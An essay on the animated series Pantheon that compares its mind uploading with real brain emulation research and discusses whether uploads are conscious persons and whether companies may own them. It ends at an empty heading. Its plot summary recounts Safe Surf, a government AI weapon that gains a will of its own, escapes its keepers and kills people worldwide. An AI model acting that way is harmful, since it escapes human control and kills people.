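# Pantheon: the animated series about uploaded minds as a parable for digital minds

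## The series and how uploading works in it

*Pantheon* is an American animated science-fiction drama for adults. It has sixteen episodes over two seasons and is about people whose minds run on computers after a machine has scanned and destroyed their brains. The characters call such a mind an uploaded intelligence, or UI. Craig Silverstein created the series from short stories by Ken Liu, a former Microsoft software engineer. The studio Titmouse animated it. Uploading is also the distant goal of whole brain emulation, a small research field that tries to build computer models of brains detailed enough to behave as the originals would.

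Silverstein chose the format before he had a story. He told Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that he had wanted to make an hour-long animated drama for adults and had then searched a list of works that the television network AMC held the rights to. The list included Liu's collection *The Hidden Girl and Other Stories*. The writers began work in 2018. AMC (2020) announced an order for two seasons of eight episodes each in a press release on 10 March.

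Season one ran from 1 September to 13 October 2022 on AMC+, the network's subscription service, which even Silverstein did not have. In January 2023, AMC cancelled the series and removed it from the service, although season two was already finished. Amazon's Prime Video released season two that October, but only in Australia and New Zealand. Netflix released season one in November 2024 and season two in February 2025, and most of the fans Molinsky met had found the series there.

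The series draws on six stories from the collection, which Liu (2020), in *AMC Greenlights Pantheon Based on My Stories*, recommended to readers who wanted the originals:

- "Altogether Elsewhere, Vast Herds of Reindeer"
- "Seven Birthdays"
- "Staying Behind"
- "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain"
- "The Gods Will Not Be Chained"
- "The Gods Will Not Be Slain"

Liu himself refers to seven stories. The series opens with the plot of "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", in which a girl gets messages from her dead father. "Staying Behind" takes place much later, when most people have uploaded and the physical world is emptying, and its characters do not appear in the series. Silverstein's main addition is Caspian Keyes, a clone raised to complete the work of the man he was copied from. Silverstein had been considering that plot before he read Liu.

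### The plot

Maddie Kim, a bullied fourteen-year-old in Sacramento, starts getting emoji messages from her father, David, two years after his death. David was a programmer at the technology company Logorhythms, and he agreed to let it scan his brain when he became terminally ill. Logorhythms told his family that the upload had failed, then put the uploaded David to work. Laurie Lowell, a former Wall Street investment manager and the first successful UI, has already escaped the company's system, and she helps Maddie get David out too.

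The head of Alliance Telecom, an Indian rival, kidnaps one of his own engineers, Vinod Chanda, and uploads him by force. Chanda escapes, kills his boss and sends the plans for UIs to institutions around the world. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and Iran all have their own UIs and use them against each other. Caspian, who is seventeen, learns that his parents are Logorhythms agents and that he is a clone of Stephen Holstrom, the company's dead founder. At the end of season one, Laurie records a message revealing the UIs to the world. Chanda destroys her servers with a missile, David uses himself up broadcasting the message, and the internet goes down.

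In season two, Caspian writes a cure for the defect that is killing the UIs, and the cure develops into a separate mind called MIST. Holstrom's followers act before Caspian does and upload Holstrom from his frozen brain. The US government releases Safe Surf, a program that hunts and deletes UIs. Holstrom prepares a pandemic to drive the rest of humanity to upload. To stop him, Caspian uploads himself and holds on to Holstrom until Safe Surf destroys Holstrom. MIST saves what is left of Caspian and takes twenty years to rebuild him.

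He wakes to a large uploaded society at odds with the people who have kept their bodies. Maddie speaks for the embodied. She and Caspian have a grown son, Dave. Julius Pope, the former head of Logorhythms, releases Safe Surf, which now has a will of its own and kills people around the world, including Dave. Caspian persuades it to leave for space, and dies. The last episode moves to the far future, where Maddie, now uploaded, uses the power of a star to run billions of simulated worlds and gets Caspian back through one of them. They choose to start over inside a simulation, on the day of the first episode.

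### From brain to code

Every UI begins with a destructive scan, which the second episode shows most clearly. Chanda wakes in an operating room as a laser works down through his exposed brain, recording the tissue layer by layer and burning it away. Silverstein told Molinsky that he had not understood what such a scan involved until the writers and artists had to draw it, and that he kept the scene because "this is the way it would go." The scan kills a living patient, so no UI has a living original. The brain can also be scanned after death, as when Holstrom's followers upload him about eighteen years after he died.

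The scan produces code. Liu described the premise to Molinsky as a change of hardware, in which the mind is a program that runs on the brain but could run just as well on silicon. In the series, that hardware is a set of servers in a physical location. When Logorhythms finds and destroys the servers David has fled to, Laurie's husband Cody buys new ones and hides them in a basement. A UI also needs surroundings to experience, and whoever controls the servers controls those surroundings. Alliance keeps Chanda in a repeating loop with no memory of his death so that he continues working for the firm. Whether any company has the right to do this is one of the main disputes in the series.

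A UI that escapes its loop can reach anything on a network. David calls his family on Maddie's phone and redirects a missile, Laurie floods Logorhythms' systems with traffic, and Chanda steals nuclear codes. UIs also think faster than people. In "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", Dr Waxman, the scientist responsible for David's upload, admits that the upload was faster than the living David and never tired.

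People can copy, delete and restore this code like any other file. Logorhythms keeps a spare copy of David, on which Caspian tests several cures that fail, and the company deletes the cured David once it has what it wants. Before her last message goes out, Laurie asks Cody not to restore her from the source code in Norway. A restored Laurie would presumably know nothing of what had happened to her since that copy was made.

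These powers have one large limit, the integrity flaw. The more processing power a UI uses, the faster its mind decays. The flaw appears first in Laurie, who glitches more and more often. Caspian reads her code and David's and traces the flaw to memory. Governments know about it but hide it from their own UIs, who refuse to believe David's warning. Holstrom kills Zhong Shuchun, a Chinese UI, and uses her code to slow the decay in other UIs, but only Caspian's cure stops it.

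Ordinary software does not wear out with use, and its backups do not degrade. The flaw is there for the drama, since UIs who could launch missiles without harming themselves would have little need for two teenagers' help. The closest real concern is that a mind changes as it learns, so a model with slightly wrong learning rules could drift away from the person it started as, whether it ran fast or slowly.

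### What a real emulation would need

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews real research on brain emulation, a field for which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up a roadmap in 2008. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

They also distinguish simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. A simulation matches a brain's output, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The plot depends on David being an emulation, since his memories of his family are why they accept him.

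To build one, researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal. After it dies, they map its connectome, the wiring between its neurons. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and photograph these with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section while people correct the errors. Finally, the researchers build a model from both sets of data and test it against recordings they have held back, or give it a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

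The scan in *Pantheon* is realistic in that it destroys the brain, as real mapping does. One method that researchers have used on flies closely resembles Chanda's laser. An ion beam shaves away the surface of the tissue between images.

The series skips the step of recording neural activity. Nobody measures David's neurons at work, and Holstrom's could not have been measured because his brain was frozen. Recording matters because a wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but only roughly how strongly or to what effect. That depends on receptors and ion channels, about which electron microscopes pick up little. Zanichelli and colleagues call the step from structure to function an unsolved problem. A human upload would be least able to avoid that step, because they see no current or near-future way to record every cell in a brain of that size. Even in a mouse, scattered light hides individual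 neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres down. Their figures for autumn 2025 show how far each kind of work had got.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded together, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten data sets | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | 70–80% |
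| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Roughly the top third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Up to about 100 from one probe |

Cost is part of the reason the lower rows have so little in them. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Better AI has since reduced the cost of checking. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest tracing methods bring it down to about the cost of imaging, at least for pieces of a cubic millimetre. The human sample in the table filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill at least two zettabytes,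 more than a million times as much.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain do exist. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the Digital Twin Brain, has 86 billion simplified neurons and runs on about 14,000 graphics processors. Its makers estimated the connections from medical scans in blocks three millimetres across, so the wiring is statistical and doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. It runs 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so a UI at that speed would take two to four months to experience one day, whereas the UIs in *Pantheon* think faster than the people around them.

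### The flies

The research comes closest to the fiction with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring of an adult fly's brain into a working model with more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million connections. (These details come from the 2025 report, which Shiu co-wrote.) Each model neuron adds up the signals that reach it, slowly leaks the total away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and the likely chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. The team had to fit one number by hand, a scale for the strength of all synapses, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for feeding to about 80% of its maximum.

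With that single adjustment, 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming were correct when the team checked them against recordings from real flies and experiments that switched particular neurons on or off. This is a strong result for such a simple model, and it supports the idea that much of the brain's function comes from its wiring. But the result covers only two well-studied circuits, and the model leaves out electrical junctions between cells, spontaneous firing, and almost all of the slower chemical signals that change how a brain responds.

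In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected this model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, written for the company, Andregg (2026) called the result a real uploaded animal with 91% accuracy in its behaviour. That percentage matches the score of the earlier model, which had no body, so it is poor evidence about the new one. Andregg acknowledged that the fly has no rules for changing its synapses and cannot form long-term memories.

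Eon Systems' more sober technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model responds. Software then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body, out of more than a thousand in a real fly. The engineers chose by hand how much each one counts. Separate controllers, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, turn these readings into steps, turns or grooming. The virtual fly's vision runs but has little influence on what it does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

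That August, *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) showed how misleading a lifelike body can be. Tuthill's team connected the wiring of a roundworm to the body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, despite having a worm's brain. Because training can produce a realistic walk whatever brain is used, the gait of Eon's fly is weak evidence about its brain. This does not undermine the earlier predictions about feeding and grooming, which Shiu's team had tested on living animals.

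Maps of the fly's nervous system have also improved. Earlier ones left out how it connects with the body, but in June 2026 *Nature* published one that includes those connections, which The Transmitter covered in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. By September there was a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* described how programmers quickly used it to play the video game *Doom*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind such demonstrations where he could find it. Most of them did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the fly in his title, which plays a rhythm game, had trained on a single track and made little use of its eyes. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies,"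 and the evidence favors his view over Andregg's.

Liu told Molinsky that uploading is "not as far away as people think" and that the research behind it is going on now. The research is under way, but whether uploading is closer than people think depends on what they think. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away". A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. AI may well make the tracing much faster, but it is less clear how much it can help with recording from deep inside a living brain. Size is also only part of the gap, since a David built the way Eon built its fly could not keep a memory of being reunited with Maddie.

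Liu does not believe that uploading a brain alone would capture a person, because moods and personality also depend on the rest of the body, including the microbes in the gut. In *Pantheon*, however, David's personality is intact after a scan of only his brain. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation would have to include the body.

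## Whether an upload is a person, and whether a company can own one

In "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", Maddie's mother accuses Dr Waxman of bringing her husband back to life and keeping him prisoner. Her accusation depends on four claims:

1. The uploaded David is conscious.
2. He is David, or at least he is a person.
3. Nobody can own a person.
4. Logorhythms makes him work for its profit without his consent.

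If all four are true, the company is using forced labour. The first two are old problems in philosophy. Few people would dispute the third. The fourth depends on how much of David the company is running.

### Whether the upload is conscious

*Mind Uploading*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2014), divides theories of consciousness into two camps. Biological theorists believe that only living tissue can be conscious. If they are right, David died in the scanner and his upload feels nothing. Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but notes that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

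In his main argument, Chalmers imagines replacing a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that she is conscious. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, hers must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually during the replacement. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. A gradual loss would mean that she was badly wrong about her own mind while still reasoning normally. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

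The argument works only if the substitutes are perfect, and Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram is enough to build them. A functionalist can reply that an emulation should also copy the chemistry missing from the diagram, but this might make the task too large to complete. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that certainty isn't necessary. They think it reasonable to give an emulated human at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having interests that matter morally, and unreasonable to give it less than a 1% chance of having interests comparable to a human's. Even 1% is far more risk than people accept from airlines or drinks companies. By this standard, Logorhythms needed to be almost sure that its program felt nothing, and it had no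 grounds for that.

### Whether he is David

A conscious upload could still be someone new. Chalmers gives one argument on each side, using a man who happens to be called Dave.

The argument against survival begins with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, and it is natural to say that the one with the body is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If the digital one is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn it into him.

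In the argument for survival, Dave has 1% of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. It seems wrong to say he dies in any particular month, so he is presumably still there at the end. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds, with no obvious speed at which it becomes fatal. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once.

Chalmers thinks that each side has a good reply. Those who believe in survival can say that Dave lives on as both beings, even though he cannot be identical to two separate people. This follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that surviving in this sense matters and strict identity does not. Those who deny survival can say that the intermediate stages are essential. A ship remains the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship. This second reply counts against survival in *Pantheon*,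 where nothing takes over the tissue's work as the laser burns it away.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a related case, teleportation into a body made of new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies.

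The series turns this disagreement into a family problem. Maddie accepts David more quickly than her mother, Ellen, does, although Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet* describes the family as quickly accepting him. Ellen has a new partner, Gabe, and at first she refuses to speak to the upload. When she does, they agree that they cannot be a couple again but can be close friends. Her refusal is weak evidence that he is someone else, because once she talks to him she treats him as David. Twenty years later, she has uploaded herself.

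The company's spare copy of David is a harder case. Maddie travels to Norway intending to have it deleted, then lets Caspian test his cure on it because she wants to see her father. Nobody asks the copy for consent, and Logorhythms deletes it once it is cured. On Parfit's view, David survived in the copy until the company deleted it. If the copy was someone else, the company killed a man who had David's memories. Another backup would not have solved this because, as Bradley and Saad point out, backups reduce the wrong of destroying people only by creating more people to be wronged.

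Yair, an Israeli agent, and Farhad, an Iranian scientist, present the reverse problem. Holstrom damages both so badly that they choose to merge. The merged mind cannot be identical to both, since they were two different people, though each might survive in it to some degree. Caspian had refused Yair the cure after seeing what he had done, and it is also unclear whether the merged mind should be blamed for Yair's actions.

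In *Staying Behind* (Liu, 2020), a grieving son concludes that his mother did not survive being uploaded. While dying, she refuses to upload and makes her family promise to respect this. Her husband argues that she could have herself erased later if she disliked it, but could not come back from death. When she is barely conscious, her husband has her taken away and scanned. An email then arrives in her name that begins "I was wrong", describes a life of ecstasy and asks her children to join her. Her daughter weeps, but her son decides that a copy wrote it, because his real mother believed that death gives life its meaning.

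The email can't settle the question, because a copy might write it, but so might a woman who had changed her mind after an overwhelming experience. Her husband wronged her in either case, by overriding her refusal if she survived or by having her killed if she did not.

### A person even if not the same person

Logorhythms would gain little by proving that its upload is not David. The upload's claim to David's house, name and marriage depends on whether it is David, but the right not to be owned does not. Chalmers similarly supposes that a digital copy would have some rights, though not the original's claim to his possessions and friends.

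Denying that the upload is David could even hurt the company, because the only consent it has is the one David gave before the scan. If the upload is someone else, he never agreed to anything. Even if he is David, he agreed to a procedure that might save him, not to work without pay.

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an imaginary emulation in the 2080s, built by a company called OpenMind from the combined brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She isn't a continuation of any one person's life, but she ends up with at least the mental abilities of a normal adult, and her claim to decent treatment rests on those abilities.

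Liu's doubt that a brain without its body is the whole person also bears more on identity than on personhood. Without his hormones and gut microbes, David might have different moods and seem less like himself. But people whose moods change because of illness or medication are still people. Mandelbaum considers the missing body a fairly small obstacle, since engineers who could copy a brain could also give it simulated senses and limbs. Those would replace the body as a source of sensation, but they would do less to replace hormones, which he counts among the things a wiring diagram misses.

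### Running only the useful part

Waxman's confession, which an actress reads on Molinsky's podcast, is the most useful scene for the question of ownership. He says that Logorhythms first tried to run only the patterns in David's brain for circuit design. The company's lawyers claimed in a memo that this know-how was its intellectual property. The engineers left out language and kept to numbers, geometry and logic, believing that this would exclude whatever made David a person.

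The program made strange mistakes. The engineers assumed that they had misjudged which parts of David's mind were relevant, so they loaded more of them. The mistakes stopped, but the program began to use the network in odd ways. The engineers took this for research, but David was looking for his wife and daughter and had no words to ask for help.

The memo is weak even as an argument about property. An employer normally owns the designs an engineer produces for it and can protect its trade secrets, but the engineer takes his general skill to his next job. The memo also covered only David's skill, so it applied to less and less of what the engineers were running as they loaded more of him. Waxman mentions no second memo.

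They began with a partial emulation of David, which is harder to judge than a complete one. Chalmers's argument about neurons does not apply, because he replaces each part with something that does the same job, and a partial emulation leaves parts out. A program that only lays out circuits might be no more of a person than a calculator, while one with nearly all of David's mind would be a person if uploads can be people at all. Nobody knows at what point between the two a program becomes a person, and a company has a reason to keep adding parts as long as the work improves.

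The company also can't rely on the program to object, because Logorhythms had removed its ability to speak, which would have been the clearest sign that someone was there. Usefulness is also a poor test of whether someone is there. Early in her training, Emma can do almost no useful work and her thinking resembles a dream or psychosis. Bradley and Saad think she plausibly already has sensations and emotions, so an incomplete mind might suffer without being able to report it.

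The story implies that the skill could not work properly without the rest of David. To support this idea, Silverstein told Freethink about a study in which researchers attached sensors to master chess players. They expected only the analytical parts of the brain to be active, he said, but found that the emotional centres were active too. Silverstein did not give the study's authors, title or date, so his account is the only evidence for it. Even if he remembers it correctly, activity in the emotional centres does not show that good chess requires them, and chess programs beat every human player without them.

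Mandelbaum has a better argument, which is that an upload without desires would do nothing of its own accord, and desires seem to involve feeling something. A company that wanted a self-directed engineer might therefore have to run his feelings as well as his intellect. But Mandelbaum also accepts that cars and calculators work without motives of their own, because people supply the purpose. Logorhythms could likewise have given its program one task at a time. A partial emulation may therefore be useful without being a person, and the series makes its moral question easier by having the attempt to build one fail.

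### Chanda's working day

Unlike David, Chanda never agreed to be scanned. His boss, Ajit Prasad, has him killed in the scanner as punishment for meeting a competitor. Chanda's upload is kept in a loop, repeating the same workday. There he learns the truth from Prasad's earlier victims, people from the slums of Mumbai whose uploads had failed. They help him recover his memories and teach him what a UI can do, and he escapes without alerting the company.

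Little of this has to be painful, since a man who thinks he will go home afterwards may quite enjoy a day at the office. Bradley and Saad give Emma a similar life. OpenMind finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good holiday, so it keeps returning her to productive states like that one. Erasing a worker's memory spares him the dread of another identical day, but it also takes away his chance to notice the pattern and refuse, so his labour is forced even if he enjoys it.

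Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explores what an economy of such workers might look like in his book *The Age of Em*, which he summarised on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. In his scenario, factories could make emulated workers, or ems, as fast as they could build the hardware, so competition would push wages down to near subsistence. Most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. After about a century of its own time, or one calendar month, its mind would be too inflexible to compete and it would have to retire.

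Hanson's speed gives a sense of how much experience a company like Alliance could create. Suppose that Chanda's workday lasts eight hours, restarts as soon as it ends, and runs at 1,000 times human speed. Each workday then takes 28.8 seconds, and 3,000 of them fit into a calendar day. The general rule, for minds that run without a break, is:

**years of experience per calendar year = speed-up × number of copies**

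One Chanda would therefore live through 1,000 years, or about 1.1 million workdays, in each calendar year. A hundred copies, an arbitrary number, would live through 100,000 years. The speed is far beyond present technology. Emma's treatment is on a much larger scale than Chanda's. One stage of her training involves about 10 million years of experience in just under two calendar years, which would take roughly 5,000 copies at Hanson's speed.

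A defender of this economy could reply that many people would choose such lives. Hanson notes that near-subsistence wages have been normal for most of human history, and few would say that none of those lives were worth living. An em might also copy itself willingly. According to LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation*, uploads in his 1994 essay keep copying themselves for work until a copy earns only what it costs to run.

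This reply is fair for a worker who knows the terms and can stop, but it doesn't apply to Chanda, who never consented, or to David, who agreed to something else. Consent would also become less informative over time. The same LessWrong entry warns that the values of the most-copied uploads could come to dominate. If employers copy mainly those who like the work, nearly every worker will agree to it, however bad the terms are.

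Bradley and Saad add that a company cannot justify shaping a mind by citing consent that the shaping itself produced. They also argue that no amount of pleasure would make up for the harm, just as giving someone a gift does not undo punching them in the nose. Pleasure given to one copy also does nothing for another copy that was harmed.

Jim Rutt, the host, argued that ordinary AI would probably come first and leave little reason to build ems, in which case Hanson's economy may never arrive. Hanson thought AI would take centuries at its past rate of progress, but developments since favour Rutt. Hanson's fallback argument is that even if AI comes first, ems need only be the best at some jobs.

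### What protection would require

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma: it creates her for use, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. The company does most of this for safety, since it must check that she will not harm people once it releases her. Bradley and Saad therefore conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone finds a decent way to make them safe.

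Pay alone would not be enough, because Emma could not look for other work and might have no access to the money. Appointing an officer to represent her inside the company would not be enough either, because other organisations and countries would also be using her. Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest legal protections, bans on some designs, and a tax that rises with the signs that a system has interests and with how badly its owner treats it. Silverstein told Freethink that season two also explores a machine tax, but one meant to help people who have lost their jobs to machines.

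Laws offer limited protection to an upload whose code a criminal has. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, proposes protecting uploads with cryptography instead. Each upload would live in a virtual home it controls, and could decide what to see and hear and when to pause. A technique called indistinguishability obfuscation would scramble the code for the upload and its home together, so that a computer could run it but the computer's owner could not read or alter it.

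Scrambling doesn't prevent copying or rewinding. Someone could save a snapshot of the upload and try a billion messages on it until one produced the desired answer. To prevent this, Christiano proposes a small tamper-proof device that numbers and signs each input. The home rejects any input without the right signature and number, so a second copy cannot run without the upload's permission. Together, the two measures would have made Chanda's repeated day impossible.

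The main obstacle is speed. Christiano estimates that present methods of obfuscation would slow a digital mind by a factor of around ten billion, so one second of experience would take more than 300 years. He thinks better methods might reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, or only to 10,000, and he expects that most digital people would never have such protection. Obfuscation also works only if no unprotected copy survives. David could not have used it, because Logorhythms made the scan and kept the file. Protecting someone in his position would require regulating the scanning itself.

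Renee and Charlie Dugan, a boy with the premature-ageing disease progeria, upload themselves to promote digital immortality, and Safe Surf kills them on a live feed. After a public outcry, governments introduce private, regulated data centres to protect UIs.

| Protection | Bradley and Saad | Christiano | The series' data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against deletion | Implied by the wrong of destroying Emma | None: whoever runs the hardware can stop the program | Their main purpose, though extremists bomb one |
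| Control of surroundings | Implied by the wrongs of confinement and deception | Yes, through the scrambled home | UIs have a large virtual world, but depend on regulated hardware |
| Against copying and rewinding | Implied by their objections to creating and erasing Emmas | Yes, through the signing device | Unclear |
| Fair work | Implied by the wrong of exploitation | Partial: an upload can pause itself | Unclear |
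| Political voice | Implied by the wrong of disenfranchisement | None | A delegate speaks for UIs before a human council |

The data centres and Christiano's scheme would work best together, because guards can protect a server from a bomb but cannot stop its operator from secretly copying the people on it. Legal personhood would also make UIs responsible for their actions. Once free, Chanda burns down Prasad's house and kills him and his family, which is murder if Chanda is a person rather than a faulty piece of Alliance's software. Silverstein asked Freethink what a life sentence would mean for someone who might live for thousands of years.

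## Made minds and the simulated universe

Some digital minds in *Pantheon*, called CIs, are made by somebody rather than scanned from a person. Unlike a UI, which can remember a childhood and a family, a CI has no earlier life of its own, although its code may come from people who had one. Fans disagree about what "CI" stands for. The fan-written Heroes Wiki expands it as "Cloud Intelligence", while others prefer "computational intelligence". "Cloud" is more likely, because the series based its first CI on a character in Liu's fiction who is a native of the cloud.

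Pantheon Wiki's fan-written *Uploaded Intelligence* also counts the merged Yair and Farhad as a CI. That stretches the definition, since the merged mind has two childhoods and a CI is supposed to have none.

### MIST

The first CI begins as a treatment for the decay of UIs. According to Pantheon Wiki, UIs decay because they think so fast that they accumulate more memories than a human mind is used to holding. Caspian learns that people with degenerative brain diseases improve in the company of those they love, and he guesses that a UI similarly needs another UI's code built into its own. The analogy is loose, since company doesn't give a patient new brain tissue. Caspian combines emotional code from David and Laurie under the working title Modulated Integrated Source Template, or MIST.

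The cure works on the spare copy of David. When Holstrom's followers then lock Caspian and Maddie in a room, the cure helps them get out, and on the flight to Washington it tells Maddie that it is her sister. Maddie compares it to a tumour and wants to destroy it. Caspian stops her because they can't make another cure. MIST at first survives because she is useful, which is also why Logorhythms kept David.

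In Washington, the husband of Joey Coupet, an American UI, holds Caspian at gunpoint and demands the cure for his wife. The cure is MIST, who asks Maddie how she feels about her and, once Maddie has answered, decides for herself to cure Joey.

Maddie later builds MIST a body from a rice cooker, four legs and a tablet, and the two of them rescue Caspian from Yair. MIST then offers to fight Holstrom so that Caspian will not have to upload himself. Holstrom instead tells her that Safe Surf is a greater danger to digital beings than he is, and she hesitates and retreats. Maddie calls her a mistake she should have deleted. MIST leaves with the cure, so Caspian uploads without it, but she comes back in time to save part of him. During the twenty years she spends rebuilding him, she also helps Maddie raise Dave, until Maddie cuts her off for trying to help Dave upload.

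In Liu's "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain", Maddie names her new sister Mist after the emoji of a bridge in fog that the sister uses in place of a name. TV Tropes' *Characters from Pantheon*, another fan-written guide, notes that Liu's Mist is less childlike. She thinks so quickly that she is in effect older than Maddie, who takes a while to realise it. The series makes her an eager newborn, who is easier to love but less believable. After uploading, Ellen says that three weeks of ordinary time are five years for her at full speed, which is about 87 times human speed. At that rate, MIST would live through about seven years in a month.

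Pantheon Wiki adds that every cure produces a CI, and that each cure works only an unknown number of times before someone has to make another. If so, the uploaded society of the later episodes may depend on a supply of new minds created as medicine. Creating a mind for use is one of the wrongs that Bradley and Saad list in the case of Emma. The donors' consent is also in question. Laurie had asked Cody not to restore her. Using part of her is not the same as restoring her, but nobody could ask whether she would have minded.

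### Safe Surf

Safe Surf grows out of a tracking program that Waxman gives Ellen in season one so that David and Laurie can contact the other UIs. In season two, the internet is still down and the public is angry, and at Ellen's suggestion the US government recruits Waxman to turn his tracker into a weapon. The weapon is tested in *Reign of Winter*, the online game that Maddie used to play with her father, and the players are delighted to be back. The government then strengthens the program with AI, although Waxman worries that this will make it harder to control.

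He is right to worry. Safe Surf appears on screen as a swarm of black beads that devours UIs and absorbs their code. After it kills Olivia Evans, a British UI, it can impersonate her. According to Moviefone's *Season 2 Plot*, it develops a mind of its own in that same episode, the fourth of the season. It later kills Holstrom, Renee and Charlie, then spends twenty years locked in a data centre. If it already had a mind by then, its keepers were holding a prisoner in isolation. At Ellen's working speed, those twenty years would feel like more than 1,700.

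Pope frees Safe Surf because, as a felon, he may not upload, and he would rather destroy the UIs than die while they live on. But Safe Surf starts killing embodied humans instead. According to TV Tropes, it has concluded that uploaded minds are now the dominant form of life, and it means the killings as a peace offering to them. One of the robots it controls throws Pope off a ledge. Killing was the only way its makers had taught it to deal with other minds, so it uses killing to seek peace with the UIs.

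SafeSurf asks the UIs to let it live among them, and they refuse. Caspian can communicate with it and partly control it because traces of its code have been in him since it destroyed Holstrom. He persuades it to go into space, where it can learn and change without hurting anyone, but the traces of its code then kill him.

### What the contrast claims

MIST, who comes from the feelings of two people who loved their families, mostly protects others, while Safe Surf, which comes from a weapon, kills. The series' message seems to be that made minds are shaped by what they were made from and what they were made for, and that even the worst can improve if someone offers them a better future.

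Two characters who differ in almost every way are weak evidence for this. Good treatment can't be the whole explanation, because Maddie wants to delete MIST almost as soon as they meet, and MIST helps her anyway. Human material can't be the whole explanation either, because Safe Surf absorbs Olivia and several other people without becoming any gentler, unless its wish for a home came from them.

The more basic objection is that the writers chose both outcomes. MIST's talk with Holstrom could have ended with her joining him, and the series would then have been a warning against trusting a made mind because it calls itself your sister. Safe Surf changes its mind only through a coincidence, since the one person who can reach it has its code inside him. His success gives no reason to think anyone could talk a real weapon out of killing.

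Nobody in these episodes set out to create either mind, which is a more modest idea and depends less on the plot. Caspian wanted a repair and the government wanted something like an antivirus program, so neither had considered what they would owe to the mind they made. Someone could make that mistake whether the mind turned out kind or murderous.

### The last episode

"Deep Time" ends far in the future, after a jump of 117,649 years according to PopMatters, though other summaries give it as centuries or more than 100,000 years. The exact figure is probably right, because it is seven to the sixth power and the scenes in Liu's "Seven Birthdays" take place on birthdays that are powers of seven, from 7 to 823,543. Like Maddie, the narrator of that story lives on as software for longer than any human civilisation has lasted and still wants more time with a parent.

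Maddie hates uploading because it took her father and Caspian from her, but she eventually uploads herself. She then spends 100,000 years turning a solar system into a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star and captures its energy. The sphere powers a computer that stores the genetic code of all life, digital and embodied, and runs billions of simulated worlds.

With the help of a version of David, she uses one of these worlds to rerun the events of her own life, up to the point where she can get Caspian back. The rerun accounts for odd moments in earlier episodes, presumably including David's unexplained visit to Caspian shortly before the end. It also means the story the audience has been watching took place inside a simulation.

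Maddie brings Caspian out of it. She also revives Dave, and sends him and David to live in a simulation with Ellen and their friends. Then the being that used to be Safe Surf arrives, having grown far beyond the UIs who once refused it a home. It has helped guide Maddie to this moment to thank Caspian, whom it thinks of as its creator. Maddie and Caspian could presumably go anywhere, but they choose to enter a simulation and start again, without their memories, on the day the first emojis arrive.

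### The simulation argument

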